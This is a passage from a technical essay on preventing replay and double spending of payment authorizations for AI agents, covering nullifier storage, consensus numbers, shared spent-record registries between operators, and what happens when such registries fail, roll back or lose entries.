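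It also means that a single unspent coin keeps its whole group in storage. Suppose 5 percent of coins are never spent, perhaps because their owners have lost the keys, and that these coins are spread at random. The chance that a group eventually runs out is then

0.95^*k*

which is 44 percent for groups of 16 and under 4 percent for groups of 64. Larger groups give better privacy but almost never become deletable. Cachin and colleagues accordingly say that grouping slows the growth without bounding it.

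Quisquis, another private payment system, doesn't use nullifiers. Each payment replaces every account in its group with a new version, and only the balances of the payer and the recipient change. The size of the stored state depends on the number of active accounts, but two payments whose groups overlap can't both succeed. Cachin and colleagues prove that an attacker can therefore block somebody indefinitely by repeatedly sending payments of zero that replace the accounts the victim was about to use. This design would suit agents poorly, because they often act at the same time and retry when they fail.

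### Evolving nullifiers and Tachyon

The EthSystems prototype builds on work by Bowe and Miers, whose design lets an outside service check old nullifiers. A coin's nullifier changes over time, and the one the owner reveals depends on when the network accepts the payment. If Alice receives a coin in January and the network accepts her payment in March, she reveals the nullifier the coin has in March. Bowe leads Tachyon, a project to bring the idea to Zcash.

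1. Alice gives a *synchronization service* a key that works only for this coin and only for January and February.
2. The service calculates the coin's nullifiers for those months, checks that none of them appeared on the blockchain, and returns a short proof.
3. Alice pays with the proof and the coin's March nullifier.
4. The validators check the proof and compare the March nullifier with the recent ones they still hold.

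The service can't calculate the March nullifier, so it can't recognise Alice's payment when it appears. According to EthSystems, it also can't see the coin's value or tell that two coins Alice hands over have the same owner. Bowe and Miers call this *oblivious synchronization*. Alice doesn't have to trust the service to be honest, because a false proof would fail the validators' check. She can also switch to another service without starting again.

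Validators can then permanently delete all but the latest nullifiers. The services still need the old ones. In *Scaling Zcash*, a discussion on the Zcash community forum, Tachyon's lead developer expects the services to do about as much computation as validators now do to maintain the full set. One participant objected that this only moves responsibilities from validators to the services. Another replied that it was still better than having every validator keep every nullifier, which seems right, since a few services can store the history once instead of thousands of times. If all the services went offline, a possibility raised in the same discussion, owners would keep their coins but couldn't easily spend them until somebody rebuilt a service from an archive.

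Backups may cause ordinary users more trouble. A Zcash payment currently stores an encrypted copy of the recipient's secret data on the blockchain, so someone who loses a phone can recover the coins with a list of words. Tachyon removes this data from the blockchain, so wallets will need another way to deliver it and back it up. A participant in the discussion worried about making users keep their own transaction data when they already lose their lists of words. Tachyon's developer considers this more pressing than where to store the old nullifiers.

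Tachyon is not running yet, so Zcash's validators still keep the nullifiers. *Zcash Begins Building Tachyon for Scalable Private Payments* (Smith, 2026) reported that developers were working in September on moving Tachyon's proof technology into a library shared by several Zcash programs. The target is more than 50,000 private payments a second. At that rate, even with only one nullifier per payment, every validator would have to store about 50 terabytes of new nullifiers a year if none were deleted. The article also estimates that each node would have to process more than 500 megabytes of data a second with existing methods. *Zcash Developers Work on Response to Possible Cryptographic Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted in late November that publishing the new components would not by itself turn Tachyon on. On 3 December, *Zcash Tachyon Reframes Scaling Around Wallet State* (Smith, 2026) still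 described it as a roadmap that has to be implemented and audited.

### Why someone always has to do the remembering

All these designs shrink what validators store and give owners or services more to do. A theorem explains why they can't avoid some such trade. Christ and Bonneau (2024), in *Limits on Revocable Proof Systems, With Implications for Stateless Blockchains*, consider *n* coins and a shared state *V*, the data that every validator stores. Each owner holds a proof that a coin is unspent, which validators check against *V*. When people spend *m* of the coins, *V* changes so that the proofs for those coins stop working. The change may also break the proofs of *k* unspent coins, whose owners then need new ones. Leaving out a small constant, the theorem says that for typical sets of spent coins

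size of *V* in bits + *k* · log₂ *n* ≥ log₂(number of ways to choose *m* coins from *n*)

Someone with all the old proofs, the new *V* and a list of the *k* unspent coins whose proofs broke can identify every spent coin by testing the old proofs. Any coin whose proof fails and is not on the list must be spent. Together, *V* and the list must therefore contain enough bits to identify exactly which coins are spent.

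If 4 of 8 coins are spent, there are 70 possible sets of spent coins, and telling them apart takes just over 6 bits. If *V* has only 2 bits, the list must contain the other 4 or so. Naming one of 8 coins takes 3 bits, so at least two of the four unspent coins need new proofs.

In a large system, either the shared state or the number of owners who have to keep updating their proofs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of coins. Christ and Bonneau calculate that with 8.6 billion coins and 24,000 payments a second, the most that Visa's network can handle, about 125 million proofs would have to change every day. An owner who misses an update can't pay until someone supplies a new proof. The bound also applies to proofs that a value is absent from a growing list, such as a nullifier set.

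If a system stores all the transactions of the current epoch, as the monthly books do, owners don't have to update their proofs during that epoch. The theorem shows that no design can give the same guarantee with much less storage. Christ and Bonneau think the most promising way to handle the updates is for specialised servers to make them for users. Tachyon's synchronization services do this with added privacy. But large servers can update proofs in bulk more efficiently than small ones, so a few may end up serving almost everyone, and an attack on those few could stop many people from paying.

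An agent's gate can avoid the dilemma by letting permissions expire. An expired permission needs neither a proof nor an entry, so *n* counts only the permissions that are still valid. The gate's storage still grows in proportion to *n*, but the 300,000 actions in a five-minute window need only the 9.6 megabytes calculated earlier.

### Permissions that outlast five minutes

Most agent permissions can expire quickly, because an agent usually acts within seconds of deciding to make a payment or change a firewall rule. A registry with a short window is enough for these permissions, but some others have to last longer.

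The open mandate for shoes under 100 dollars might run for three months. The gate should keep one record of the mandate for all three months and give each purchase attempt its own token that lasts a minute. It can delete the token's nonce soon after that minute, but if it deleted the mandate's record early, the agent could get a new token and buy a second pair. CapLease's records of user decisions must likewise be kept until the issuer would no longer create a token. The number of these records grows with the number of mandates, not attempts. At 120 bytes each, 100,000 records take 12 megabytes.

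When an action needs a person's approval, the token's validity window should start at the approval rather than the request. If an agent asks on Friday evening to delete a database and a manager approves on Monday, a five-minute window that started with the request will have expired days earlier. Extending the window to a week would give a thief a week to use a stolen token. A better design stores the request as a record that can't authorize anything, then creates a short-lived token only when the manager approves. People can approve only a limited number of requests, so these records need little storage.

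The gate must keep a record of an action with an unknown outcome for longer than the action's token lasts. If a $500 transfer ends as INDETERMINATE under Schrock's rules, the token may expire a minute later. The gate could then safely delete the nonce, but it must keep the record of the operation until the bank confirms whether the transfer went through. Otherwise the user might approve the transfer again, and nobody would notice that the first one had gone through.

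Anonymous tokens can't each carry their own expiry date, because the date would help an observer tell them apart. Instead, the issuer can sign all of one month's tokens with the same key and stop accepting that key a month later. The website then deletes every spent token from that batch at once, and each agent still hides among everyone who received tokens that month. Unused tokens become worthless, which hardly matters for a quota of free website visits but does matter for prepaid money. The credits that Crapis and Buterin propose are probably the closest an agent comes to holding a private coin that shouldn't expire. But a single provider can store the used tickets, so evolving nullifiers would be worth their complexity only if a large public network had to check the tickets.

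A company can delete replay entries from the registry even if a law or contract requires it to keep records of its agents' payments for years, because those records are kept separately in a log. At a kilobyte per action, 1,000 actions a second produce about 32 terabytes of log a year, but the log can sit in cheap storage because no gate has to search it before acting. If a court orders the company to keep everything, the registry can still drop its entries after five minutes, provided the log already contains the same information. The operator can also use the log to test the deletion rule. If the same authorization instance appears twice, with the second use a few seconds after the gate deleted the entry for the first, the gate is deleting its entries too early.

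## Sharing the spent records between operators

Suppose a user approves one payment of 500 dollars, and five companies run gates that could carry it out. Each company keeps its own spent records. A thief with a copy of the authorization presents it at all five gates. Every gate finds nothing in its own records and pays, so the user loses 2,500 dollars even though no gate has accepted the authorization twice. With *k* separate stores and an authorization for *b* uses, the only limit is

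total uses ≤ *k* · *b*

The companies could send each other their new entries every minute. Every gate would then refuse an authorization that had already been used at another. But a thief who used one at all five gates before the next exchange would still get paid five times, and the companies would discover the theft only at that exchange.

A reviewer of ERC-8380 suggested publishing records to several independent servers, so that a gate could query any of them. Fatonie and colleagues replied that this works for a signed document, because any genuine copy will do. But a server with an old copy of the spent records can wrongly return "unused" even if its operator is honest, and an attacker will look for that server.

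Schrock therefore requires all gates that can reach the same service to share one set of records. Operators also have to close or control every route around the gates, such as an administrator's console, a second programming interface or a database password.

### How many parties have to agree

Gates that share records must agree on which of two requests came first. This is hard over a network, because a gate that gets no answer can't tell whether the other gate has crashed or is slow. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one gate may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement. Practical protocols assume that messages eventually arrive within some time limit, or they make random choices. It therefore helps to know how few parties need to agree.

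In the *consensus* problem, each party proposes a value, and all must settle on the same proposal even if some stop responding. The *consensus number* of a shared object is the largest number of parties that can always solve this problem using objects of that kind and ordinary shared storage. Storage that parties can only read and write has a consensus number of 1, so it can't guarantee agreement even between two parties. A store with an "insert if absent" command has no upper limit, because any number of parties can try to insert their proposals under the same key and then read whichever proposal is there.

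Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* that a payment system can prevent double spending without Bitcoin's single order for all payments, which many designers had assumed was necessary. If every account has one owner, the system has a consensus number of 1. The owner decides the order of its own payments, and everyone else only checks that the balance covers them. Incoming payments may arrive late, but they can only raise the balance, so a payment that the balance covers now will still be covered later.

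If *k* parties can withdraw from the same account, the account's consensus number is *k*. Suppose three parties share an account that holds 6 dollars. Each first writes its proposal where the others can read it. Party 1 then tries to withdraw 5 dollars, party 2 tries to withdraw 4, and party 3 tries to withdraw 3. Any two of these amounts add up to more than 6, so only the first withdrawal succeeds. The remaining balance of 1, 2 or 3 dollars matches the number of the party that withdrew, so all three parties can read the balance and adopt that party's proposal. Since the account lets its three owners agree on one proposal, running it must be at least as hard as getting three parties to agree.

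Cachin and colleagues prove that a ledger with nullifiers has a consensus number of 2 when every coin has one owner. Payments with different coins don't interfere, but each successful payment returns the current nullifier set, whose size shows how many payments came before. Two parties can use this to agree. Each writes down a proposal and spends a coin. The party that sees one nullifier came first and keeps its own proposal, and the party that sees two adopts the other's. This fails with three parties, because the last one can't tell which of the other two came first. If *k* parties can spend the same coin, they all compete to publish the same nullifier, and the consensus number is max(*k*, 2).

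*The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) studies two kinds of list. An *allow-list* contains what is permitted, and a *deny-list* contains what is not, such as revoked credentials or spent coins. An allow-list has a consensus number of 1, because a late entry only makes an honest user wait. A deny-list's consensus number is the number of parties that may prove a value is absent from it. The difference comes entirely from a rule called *anti-flickering*, which requires that once one check has found a value on the deny-list, every later check must find it too.

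Operators can copy the list of issued agent authorizations to each other without much care, because a gate with an out-of-date copy may refuse a new authorization, but only for a few seconds. They need to be more careful with the list of used authorizations, since an out-of-date copy may cause a gate to pay twice.

Two results for private payments differ, apparently because their models differ in who can submit a payment. Frey and colleagues find that an anonymous payment system's consensus number equals the size of the group in which the payer is hidden, while Cachin and colleagues get 2 however large the group is. In Frey and colleagues' model, everyone can see which computer handled a request, so a user hides behind computers that act for many wallets, and any of them could submit the same coin. In Cachin and colleagues' model, the other members of the group are decoys that can't spend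 the coin. If *k* computers could spend it, their result would also be *k*, for any *k* of at least 2.

| Shared object | Consensus number | What *k* counts |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, one owner per account | 1 | – |
| Payments, shared account | *k* | parties that can withdraw from the account |
| Nullifier ledger, one owner per coin | 2 | – |
| Nullifier ledger, shared coin | max(*k*, 2) | parties that can spend the coin |
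| Allow-list | 1 | – |
| Deny-list | *k* | parties that may prove a value is absent |

### What happens when an agent is copied

None of these papers discusses AI agents, but their results suggest that copying an agent makes its authority shared. A single agent that holds its own key and makes one payment at a time is the sole owner of its account. If an operator restores a second copy from a backup, both copies can spend from that account, and *k* rises from 1 to 2 even though nobody decided to share it.

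In Guerraoui and colleagues' network protocol, an account's owner numbers its payments and sends each one to all participants. An honest participant acknowledges only one payment with each number, and a payment goes through once more than two thirds of the participants have acknowledged it. In a trial with up to 100 participants, the protocol's basic version handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as a system based on consensus.

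Suppose ten gates use this protocol, and two copies of an agent each sign a payment numbered 5, one to a hotel and one to an airline. Each payment needs seven acknowledgements. If five gates have acknowledged the hotel payment and the other five the airline payment, neither can go through. No gate has paid twice, but the account is stuck and an honest operator can no longer make any payments from it.

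The owners of a deliberately shared account avoid this by agreeing beforehand which payment gets which number. Copies of an agent can't do so if they don't know about each other, and a thief running a copy has no reason to cooperate. The simplest remedy is to have all copies use one signing service, which acts as the account's only owner and assigns the numbers.

Delegation also changes *k*. The owner of ERC-20 tokens, a common type of Ethereum token, can approve other accounts to spend them. Cachin and colleagues cite an earlier result that the consensus number of these tokens rises and falls with the number of approved spenders. Similarly, an agent that lets three others draw on its budget creates a group that must coordinate, unless it gives each a separate share. Some blockchains, such as Sui, already process payments from separate accounts without a global order and coordinate more closely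 only when accounts are shared.

### Hoepman's clerk sets

In 2008, Hoepman proposed a way to prevent double spending in a network without a bank. Before accepting a coin, each recipient queries a *clerk set*, a subset of the network's computers, because querying every computer about every payment would take far too many messages. In one atomic step, each clerk reports any earlier payments with the coin and records the new one.

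If Alice spends the same coin at Bob's shop and at Charlie's, any honest clerk who belongs to both shops' sets will know about the first payment when the second shop asks. If up to *f* of the *n* clerks may be dishonest, any two sets must share at least *f* + 1 clerks so that at least one shared clerk is honest.

Suppose *n* = 100 and *f* = 3. Put the computers into 25 groups of four, and arrange the groups in a five-by-five grid. Each recipient asks all the computers in its own group's row and column. Every row crosses every column, so any two clerk sets share at least one whole group of four, and no more than three of those clerks can be dishonest. A row and a column together contain nine groups, or 36 computers. Hoepman's general bound is slightly higher:

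clerks = 2√(*n*(*f* + 1)) = 2√(100 · 4) = 40

If recipients could choose any of the 100 clerks, each would need to choose 52 to guarantee that any two sets shared at least four members. Fixed sets can be smaller, but the size they need grows quickly with the number of dishonest computers. With 24 dishonest computers, the bound reaches 100, and each recipient would have to ask all the clerks.

In a larger network, recipients can choose clerks at random and accept a tiny chance that a second payment goes unnoticed. With 10,000 computers, 3,000 of them dishonest, Hoepman's formula gives 446 as the number of clerks needed to keep that chance below one in a million.

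Hoepman's less demanding guarantee allows a coin to be reused a few times but not many. In the same network, 45 randomly chosen clerks are enough to stop someone from reusing a coin 100 times, or eight if the spender has no accomplices. Each extra payment gives the clerk sets another chance to overlap, so the spender is very likely to be caught well before the hundredth. Hoepman recommends this guarantee for currencies that enforce fairness in file-sharing networks and doubts that it is strong enough for real money. It could suit agents' calls to a service that costs a fraction of a cent, but not a 500-dollar transfer or a deletion, where even one repeat is unacceptable.

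The network can also choose a coin's clerks by hashing the coin's identifier. Every recipient then asks the same clerks about that coin, so one honest clerk among them is enough. If 30 percent of computers are dishonest, 12 clerks suffice, because the chance that all 12 are dishonest is 0.3¹², or about one in 1.9 million. The number of clerks needed doesn't grow with the network. But an attacker can work out in advance which clerks to bribe, so to withstand ten bribes, the network needs 22 clerks for each coin.

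Hoepman assumes that the network's membership is fixed and that an attacker can't choose a computer's identifier. These conditions may be easier to meet with agent gates than in an open file-sharing network, because the operators are usually companies with contracts. But with five operators instead of 10,000 computers, choosing clerks at random saves very little, and deciding in advance where each authorization belongs is easier.

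### Four ways to share the records

Operators can put all entries in one central store, or replicate them across a group that agrees on each entry, as a blockchain does. They can also give each authorization a *home registry*, the only place where anyone can use it up, or divide a budget among themselves before any agent spends it.

| Arrangement | Delay per action | Effect of a failure | Who sees each use | Whom operators must trust |
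|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | one round trip to the store | every gate has to stop | the store's operator | the store's operator |
| Quorum or ledger | one or more rounds of messages among many operators | none, if few enough members fail | every member with a copy | the group, usually with fewer than a third dishonest |
| Home registry | none beyond a local check if the gate is at the home, otherwise one round trip | only authorizations with that home stop | the home | the home, for its own authorizations |
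| Budget split in advance | none beyond a local check | only the failed gate's share is unavailable | the gate that admits the action | every gate to respect its share |

A central store suits a company that runs all the gates itself, and it is the easiest arrangement to get right because one database can enforce "insert if absent" for every gate. If several companies share the store, one company has to run it, and the others depend on that company's honesty and uptime. Gates farther from the store also wait longer for a reply. A round trip between London and New York takes about 70 milliseconds, while He and Yu's broker needs only about three milliseconds to reserve a nonce.

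A quorum or ledger avoids dependence on one company, but it is the slowest arrangement and lets the most parties see the entries. Nullifiers or keyed hashes can hide who an entry belongs to, though its timing remains visible. A ledger makes the most sense when the money is already on it, as with USDC payments under EIP-3009, because one transaction can then mark the nonce as used and move the funds.

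A home registry often needs no extra system if it belongs to the service that carries out the action. If only one bank can make the 500-dollar transfer, the authorization can name that bank, and the bank can keep the record. Five companies may still run gates, but each has to pass the request to the bank, which refuses all but the first. This is the best default for single actions because it needs neither a new shared database nor agreement among the gates.

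Some designs instead keep the spent records with the issuer, so every gate calls the company that granted the permission. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists three drawbacks of these calls: they delay the action, make one company's gate depend on another's servers, and reveal to the issuer when and where its agent acts. Reece therefore wants a receiving organisation to be able to decide without calling the issuer. For actions that need a person's approval, Reece also requires that organisations rely on the evidence of each approval at most once.

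An organisation can confirm that an approval is unused without contacting anyone only if no other organisation can accept it. If two organisations could accept the same approval, each would find it unused in its own registry. An approval to pay a supplier should therefore name the payment company that may act on it, so that the company needs to check only its own registry.

Revoking a permission involves a similar trade-off. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the recipient checks it entirely offline, while an online check adds delay. If the recipient has to check every token in a chain of delegations, the delay grows with the length of the chain. An operator that must call the issuer to check for revocation can use the same call to ask it to mark the authorization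 as used.

### ERC-8380's home chain

ERC-8380 applies the home-registry idea to blockchains. Each credential has one home chain, and the Guards on all other chains refuse it.

The home check does more than Fatonie and colleagues' other correction, which removed the chain identifier from the nullifier. That correction makes the nullifier the same on every chain, but each chain still keeps its own nullifier set. Without the home check, a copied agent could reuse its credential on a second chain, which has no entry for the first use.

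To move a credential to another chain, the orchestrator has to destroy it on the first chain and issue a new one on the second. If the new credential became valid before the destruction was final, an agent could briefly use both.

The draft does not cover a credential that an agent may use on either of two chains. Fatonie saw two ways to support one. A third chain could decide the order of uses for both. Or a chain could accept the use provisionally and allow time for objections. Parties who relay information between the chains would put up deposits and lose them if they lied. Both methods add delay, which may be too long for a payment with a deadline. Most agents could avoid the problem by choosing the chain before asking for the credential.

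### Splitting a budget in advance

Suppose a user allows agents to spend 1,000 dollars through four operators. Each operator gets a share of 250 and enforces it with its own records. In general, if operator *i* gets the share *b*ᵢ and the whole budget is *b*, the operators only have to ensure once that

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *b*

After that, no gate has to contact another before it pays. A thief with the agent's key could still spend all four shares, but the total would not exceed 1,000 dollars.

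The drawback is that a purchase can be too large for any one operator's share even though the total budget would cover it. If an agent wants to spend 300 dollars and each share is smaller than that, every operator has to refuse, even when the whole budget is unspent. An operator can ask another for part of its share, and the giver has to deduct the amount before the receiver adds it. If the transfer message is lost, that amount is unavailable until the operators resolve the discrepancy, which is safer than letting both spend it.

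In Guerraoui and colleagues' terms, each share is an account with one owner, so moving part of it to another operator needs no consensus. Operators need to communicate only when a share runs low, whereas a shared budget would require them to agree on every payment. They can keep a reserve at a central store to replenish low shares. For example, each operator could start with 150 dollars, with another 400 in the reserve for large or unexpected purchases.

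A permission to delete one database can't be split between operators. One operator must get the whole permission, and its gate becomes the home registry.

### False entries and who may write

If any operator can add entries to a shared store, a hostile one can mark another company's authorizations as used. For example, if two travel agencies share a nonce registry, one could learn the nonce of the other's 500-dollar booking and insert it. The other agency's agent would then be refused, and the discounted fare would expire, even though the registry still guarantees that nobody pays twice. Hoepman explicitly leaves such false entries out of the analysis of clerk sets.

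Mistakes can also block valid actions. If two issuers both number their authorizations 1, 2, 3 and so on, number 17 from one blocks number 17 from the other. The store should therefore use the issuer and the nonce together as its key. An operator can cause the same problem by loading test data into the live store or recording nonces before checking signatures.

Operators must also derive the same key from the same authorization, or a shared store won't detect the repeat. Schrock's draft includes a test in which the gate puts the same authorization in a second wrapper and checks that the key stays the same. The gate must also check that different authorizations get different keys, unless their format defines them as the same permission.

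A list of revoked credentials can be set up so that only the issuer may write to it, as Frey and colleagues describe in Sovrin, a digital identity system. Spent records are harder to protect because every gate that accepts an authorization has to record it at once. The store can still reject entries that lack evidence. Schrock requires each entry's key to come from verified evidence or from facts the gate controls, never from a value the requester picks. When a gate sends an agent a challenge, a forged or expired reply must not use up the nonce.

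A store that applies the same principle would accept an entry only with the agent's signed request. The rival travel agency knows the nonce but can't sign for the agent, so the store would reject its entry. Nullifier ledgers have this protection built in, because anyone who adds a nullifier must prove they know the coin's secret. Cachin and colleagues prove that other owners' activity can't invalidate a payment that was valid when submitted. This protection is a good reason to use nullifiers among operators that don't trust each other, even when they don't need anonymity. It no longer holds if an attacker copies the secret.

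An operator that legitimately receives a signed request can still record it as spent without carrying out the action. ERC-8380 prevents this on a blockchain by making the entry and the action happen together, but an ordinary gate can't do that with a bank transfer. Each authorization should therefore name the gate that may use it, so that only one operator can waste it. That operator should also sign its entry, so that others can trace a pattern of wasted authorizations to the operator responsible.

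Deleting a false entry to correct it is risky because, if the operator is wrong or lying about the mistake, a used authorization becomes valid again. It is safer to leave the entry in place, establish that the action did not happen, and issue a new authorization. ERC-8380 adopts this rule for a credential that an attacker has used up. The old credential stays unusable, and the orchestrator issues another under the next index.

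The operators also need to control who joins, because a company that could register a hundred false operators might outvote the honest ones in a quorum. Reece points out that computers can find and check another organisation's keys automatically, but somebody must first establish that the keys belong to that organisation. The two organisations can then maintain this trust when keys change, without having to establish it again for every transaction.

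### Who settles a dispute

Suppose the user sees two 500-dollar payments, and each of the two operators insists that its payment was the authorized one. Perhaps no company saw the whole sequence, since one issued the permission, two others ran the gates and a bank moved the money. Reece wants each participant to keep records that nobody can alter without being noticed and that others can combine into a single account of what happened.

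The issuer's records can show whether it granted one permission or two, the shared store's records can show which entry came first, and the bank's records can show whether money moved. If the store's operator is also one of the parties, its own statement about the order isn't enough, so it should sign a receipt for each entry on acceptance that includes the entry's position in the list. If the operator later presents a different order, the other parties can produce the receipts.

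Even complete records don't establish who is liable for a loss, so the operators should agree on that before they connect their gates. A reasonable rule is that an operator bears the loss if it acted without a valid entry in the store. If both operators have valid receipts for the same single-use authorization, the store has failed, and the store's operator should bear the loss. If the issuer granted two authorizations by mistake, the issuer should bear it, because neither gate could have detected the mistake.

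*CryptoConcurrency* (2022) describes a payment system in which the owners of a shared account choose how to settle their own conflicts, and the rest of the network doesn't have to trust their method. Two people who share an account could settle a conflict by phone. Two companies whose agents share a budget could do the same, provided that the disputed money stays where it is until they agree. A phone call works well for one large purchase a week, but if agents compete for the same budget many times a second, their operators need software to decide the order, or separate shares of the budget so that conflicts don't arise.

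## When the spent records are lost, rolled back or unreachable

If a nonce registry loses an entry while the authorization is still valid, the gate will accept that authorization again. Operators soon notice when the store stops altogether, but a restart that loses the last few seconds of entries is harder to spot because the store still responds to every request as usual.

### Four failures and what they reopen

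Suppose a gate admits 1,000 actions a second, each under a mandate that is valid for 60 seconds. After a failure, the number of used mandates that work again is roughly

reopened mandates ≈ actions per second × the smaller of (window, seconds of entries lost)

| Failure | Example | Used mandates that work again | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | the server restarts with an empty memory | 60,000 | up to 60 seconds |
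| Rollback to a backup | an administrator restores a copy made 20 seconds earlier | 20,000 | up to 60 seconds |
| Failover to a lagging replica | the backup server was 50 milliseconds behind | 50 | up to 60 seconds |
| Unreachable store | the network between gate and store fails | none if the gate refuses requests, every unexpired one if it stops checking | until each expires |

If the gate tolerates clocks that are five seconds off in either direction, the 60 seconds become 70.

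Restoring a nightly backup leaves this gate no better off than losing every record, because all the nonces in the backup have expired by then. Backups matter for long-lived permissions, such as the three-month mandate for shoes, where losing the record could allow a second purchase for weeks afterward.

If the store loses a mandate's entry, that mandate works only once more, because the gate records the new use. An attacker who can crash the store repeatedly may get one extra use per crash. A gate that skips the check during an outage is much worse, since it will accept the same mandate any number of times.

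If the store becomes unreachable while the gate is inserting a nonce, the gate may get no reply, and the nonce may or may not be in the registry. For locks, Valkey, a database that split off from Redis in 2024, recommends storing a random value that identifies which client made the entry. A gate can do the same with nonces. When the connection returns, the gate reads the entry and can forward the payment if the entry contains its own value and it has not already forwarded the payment.

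### A failover in which the same mandate passes twice

Suppose the registry runs on Redis, with a *primary* server that handles all insertions and a *replica* that receives copies of them. An agent presents a mandate to pay a shop 40 dollars, with the nonce 7f3a.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gate sends "insert 7f3a if absent". The primary stores the nonce in memory and reports success. |
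| 1 ms | The gate forwards the payment to the shop. |
| 2 ms | The primary loses power before it has sent the entry to the replica. |
| 10 s | Monitoring software promotes the replica to primary. |
| 15 s | The agent, which never got a reply, presents the same mandate. The new primary has no entry for 7f3a, so the insertion succeeds and the gate pays another 40 dollars. |
| 60 s | The mandate expires. |

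According to Redis' *Consistency during replication*, the primary normally reports success to the application before it sends the write to the replica. If the primary loses power in between, the replica won't have the spent record, even though everything else worked as designed. Redis' creator, antirez, described the same race for locks and concluded that adding a replica does not make them safe.

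Redis's WAIT command narrows the gap by making the application wait until a chosen number of replicas have the write or a time limit passes. Either way, it returns the number of replicas that confirmed the write, so the gate has to check that number before it pays. Even a confirmed write can disappear, because Redis makes only a "best-effort attempt" to promote the best replica. The WAITAOF command waits until servers have written the data to disk. According to Redis, a failover or restart can still lose data unless every server has written it to disk.

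A single server can lose entries too. Valkey forces its data to disk once a second by default, so a power cut can erase about the last second of nonces, which is about 1,000 nonces at this gate.

A crash on one server can also erase the data on its replicas. Valkey's *Replication* describes a primary that keeps its data only in memory and restarts automatically after a crash. It comes back empty, and the replicas then replace their data with the empty dataset. If the restart is fast enough, the monitoring software may never detect the failure. An operator who runs a registry this way should turn off automatic restarts, so that a replica that still has the nonces can take over.

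### Redlock

Lan and colleagues compare their registry to Redlock, which antirez designed to avoid depending on one primary server. Redlock uses several independent servers, usually five. With five, a client gets a *lock*, the exclusive right to work on something for a limited time, by storing a key on at least three. Any two groups of three share a server, so a second client can't get three while the first client's keys are in place.

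Kleppmann (2016), a distributed-systems researcher, objected that servers may lose the keys they store. If the keys are nonces, suppose one gate stores 7f3a on servers A, B and C. Server C crashes before writing the entry to disk and restarts without it. Another gate then stores 7f3a on C, D and E. Each gate has a majority of the five servers, so the shop is paid twice and gets 80 dollars. The same happens if C's clock jumps forward and C deletes the entry too early.

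antirez (2016) replied that operators can prevent the crash problem. They can make each server write to disk at every operation, or keep a crashed server offline until all its old keys have expired. antirez agreed that Redis should measure expiry with a monotonic clock, one that never jumps when somebody corrects the time, and planned to add it within weeks. Valkey still warns that it doesn't use one for expiry.

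Kleppmann also objects that a client may get a lock and then freeze until the lock expires, after which a second client gets it and both do the work. This matters less for nonces. If a gate freezes for two minutes after inserting a nonce, it only pays late. A second copy of the mandate still can't pass, because its nonce is already stored during the first minute and the mandate has expired after that.

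Kleppmann recommends *fencing tokens* to guard against frozen clients. These are numbers that increase with every lock, and the storage system rejects any request whose number is lower than one it has already processed. Fencing tokens would not have stopped the second 40-dollar payment, because it would have had the higher number. The gate should send the nonce to the shop as an idempotency key, so the shop can recognise that both payments have the same nonce. A shop that checks the key will then refuse the duplicate even if the registry has failed.

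An ordinary Redlock library can also cause duplicates, because programs normally release a lock once the work is finished. If a gate released its lock on a nonce this way, the mandate would become usable again right after the payment.

Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If a lock only prevents a repeated calculation or a second notification email, an occasional failure costs a few cents, and a single Redis server will do. For locks that prevent damage, Kleppmann recommends a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, or at least a database with reasonable transactional guarantees. That seems the right standard for payments. antirez defends Redlock partly for its speed, since a few servers can handle hundreds of thousands of locks a second without using a disk, but few gates need that speed. Even a transactional database may not be enough, because PostgreSQL,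 which He and Yu's broker uses, also copies data to its replicas with a delay unless the operator configures it otherwise.

### What the proofs leave out

Xu and colleagues' proof does not cover a rollback of CapLease's ledger, because they treat a rollback as the failure of a component that the proof assumes works correctly.

The harm from a rollback depends on the age of the backup. Suppose a user approves a 500-dollar transfer at 12:00, the bank makes it at 12:01, and an administrator then restores an old copy of the ledger. A copy from just after the approval contains the record of it, with its slot still marked Issued. If the agent retries, CapLease computes the same idempotency key, and the bank recognises the repeat. A copy from 11:59 has no record of the approval. If the agent presents the user's confirmation again, the ledger creates a new record. Unless the new record gets the same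 identifier as the old one, the key changes and the bank pays again. An operator can avoid this by computing the identifier from the action and the confirmation. The same key could then be recomputed even after a total loss of the ledger, and the bank would recognise the repeat as long as it still had its own record of the key.

A rollback does no harm if it also undoes the action. In Wang's ZK-ACE, a blockchain that discards its latest blocks undoes the payment together with the entry, so paying again is correct. Restoring a gate's old registry, however, doesn't undo the bank transfers the gate has already made. A merchant that delivers data before a blockchain payment is final has a similar problem, because a rollback can undo the payment but not the delivery.

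### Older systems that had to restart safely

TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, lets a returning visitor's browser send *early data*, such as a page request, with its opening message. An attacker who records that message can send it again. GnuTLS's *Anti-replay protection* describes a defence in which the server records each opening message for a limited time and rejects early data if the message is already on record.

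A restart can empty that list. Rescorla's standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, therefore advises a newly started server to reject early data until its recording window no longer includes any time before the restart. In the TLS library that Firefox uses, the server follows this advice by rejecting early data until at least one window has passed, according to comments in the library's test code on Searchfox.

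This usually delays web users by only a fraction of a second, because the browser can send the same request again once the connection is fully set up. An action gate can't rely on a resend, because even a freshly signed request doesn't show that the permission is unused.

Kerberos, a login system for company and university networks, has a stricter rule. A client proves its identity with a time-stamped message, which a server typically accepts if the stamp is within five minutes of the server's clock. Each server keeps recent messages in a *replay cache*. The 2005 Kerberos standard requires a server that has lost this cache to reject all requests until the permitted clock difference has passed.

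Five minutes may be too short, though, because clocks can disagree, which also affects a gate's deletions. If a client's clock is five minutes fast, a message sent at noon is stamped 12:05 and the server will accept it until 12:10. If the server loses its cache just after noon, it would have to wait ten minutes.

*Hash-based signatures* are a harder case because waiting doesn't help. The signer has many one-time keys, and using one for two messages can let an attacker forge signatures. SP 800-208, a 2020 recommendation from the US standards agency NIST, requires the signing device to mark a one-time key as used in permanent storage before it releases the signature. It also forbids the device from exporting its private keys, so no backup can restore a used one. An organisation that wants a spare divides the keys among several devices in advance. If one device breaks, its remaining keys are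 lost, but the others still have unused keys.

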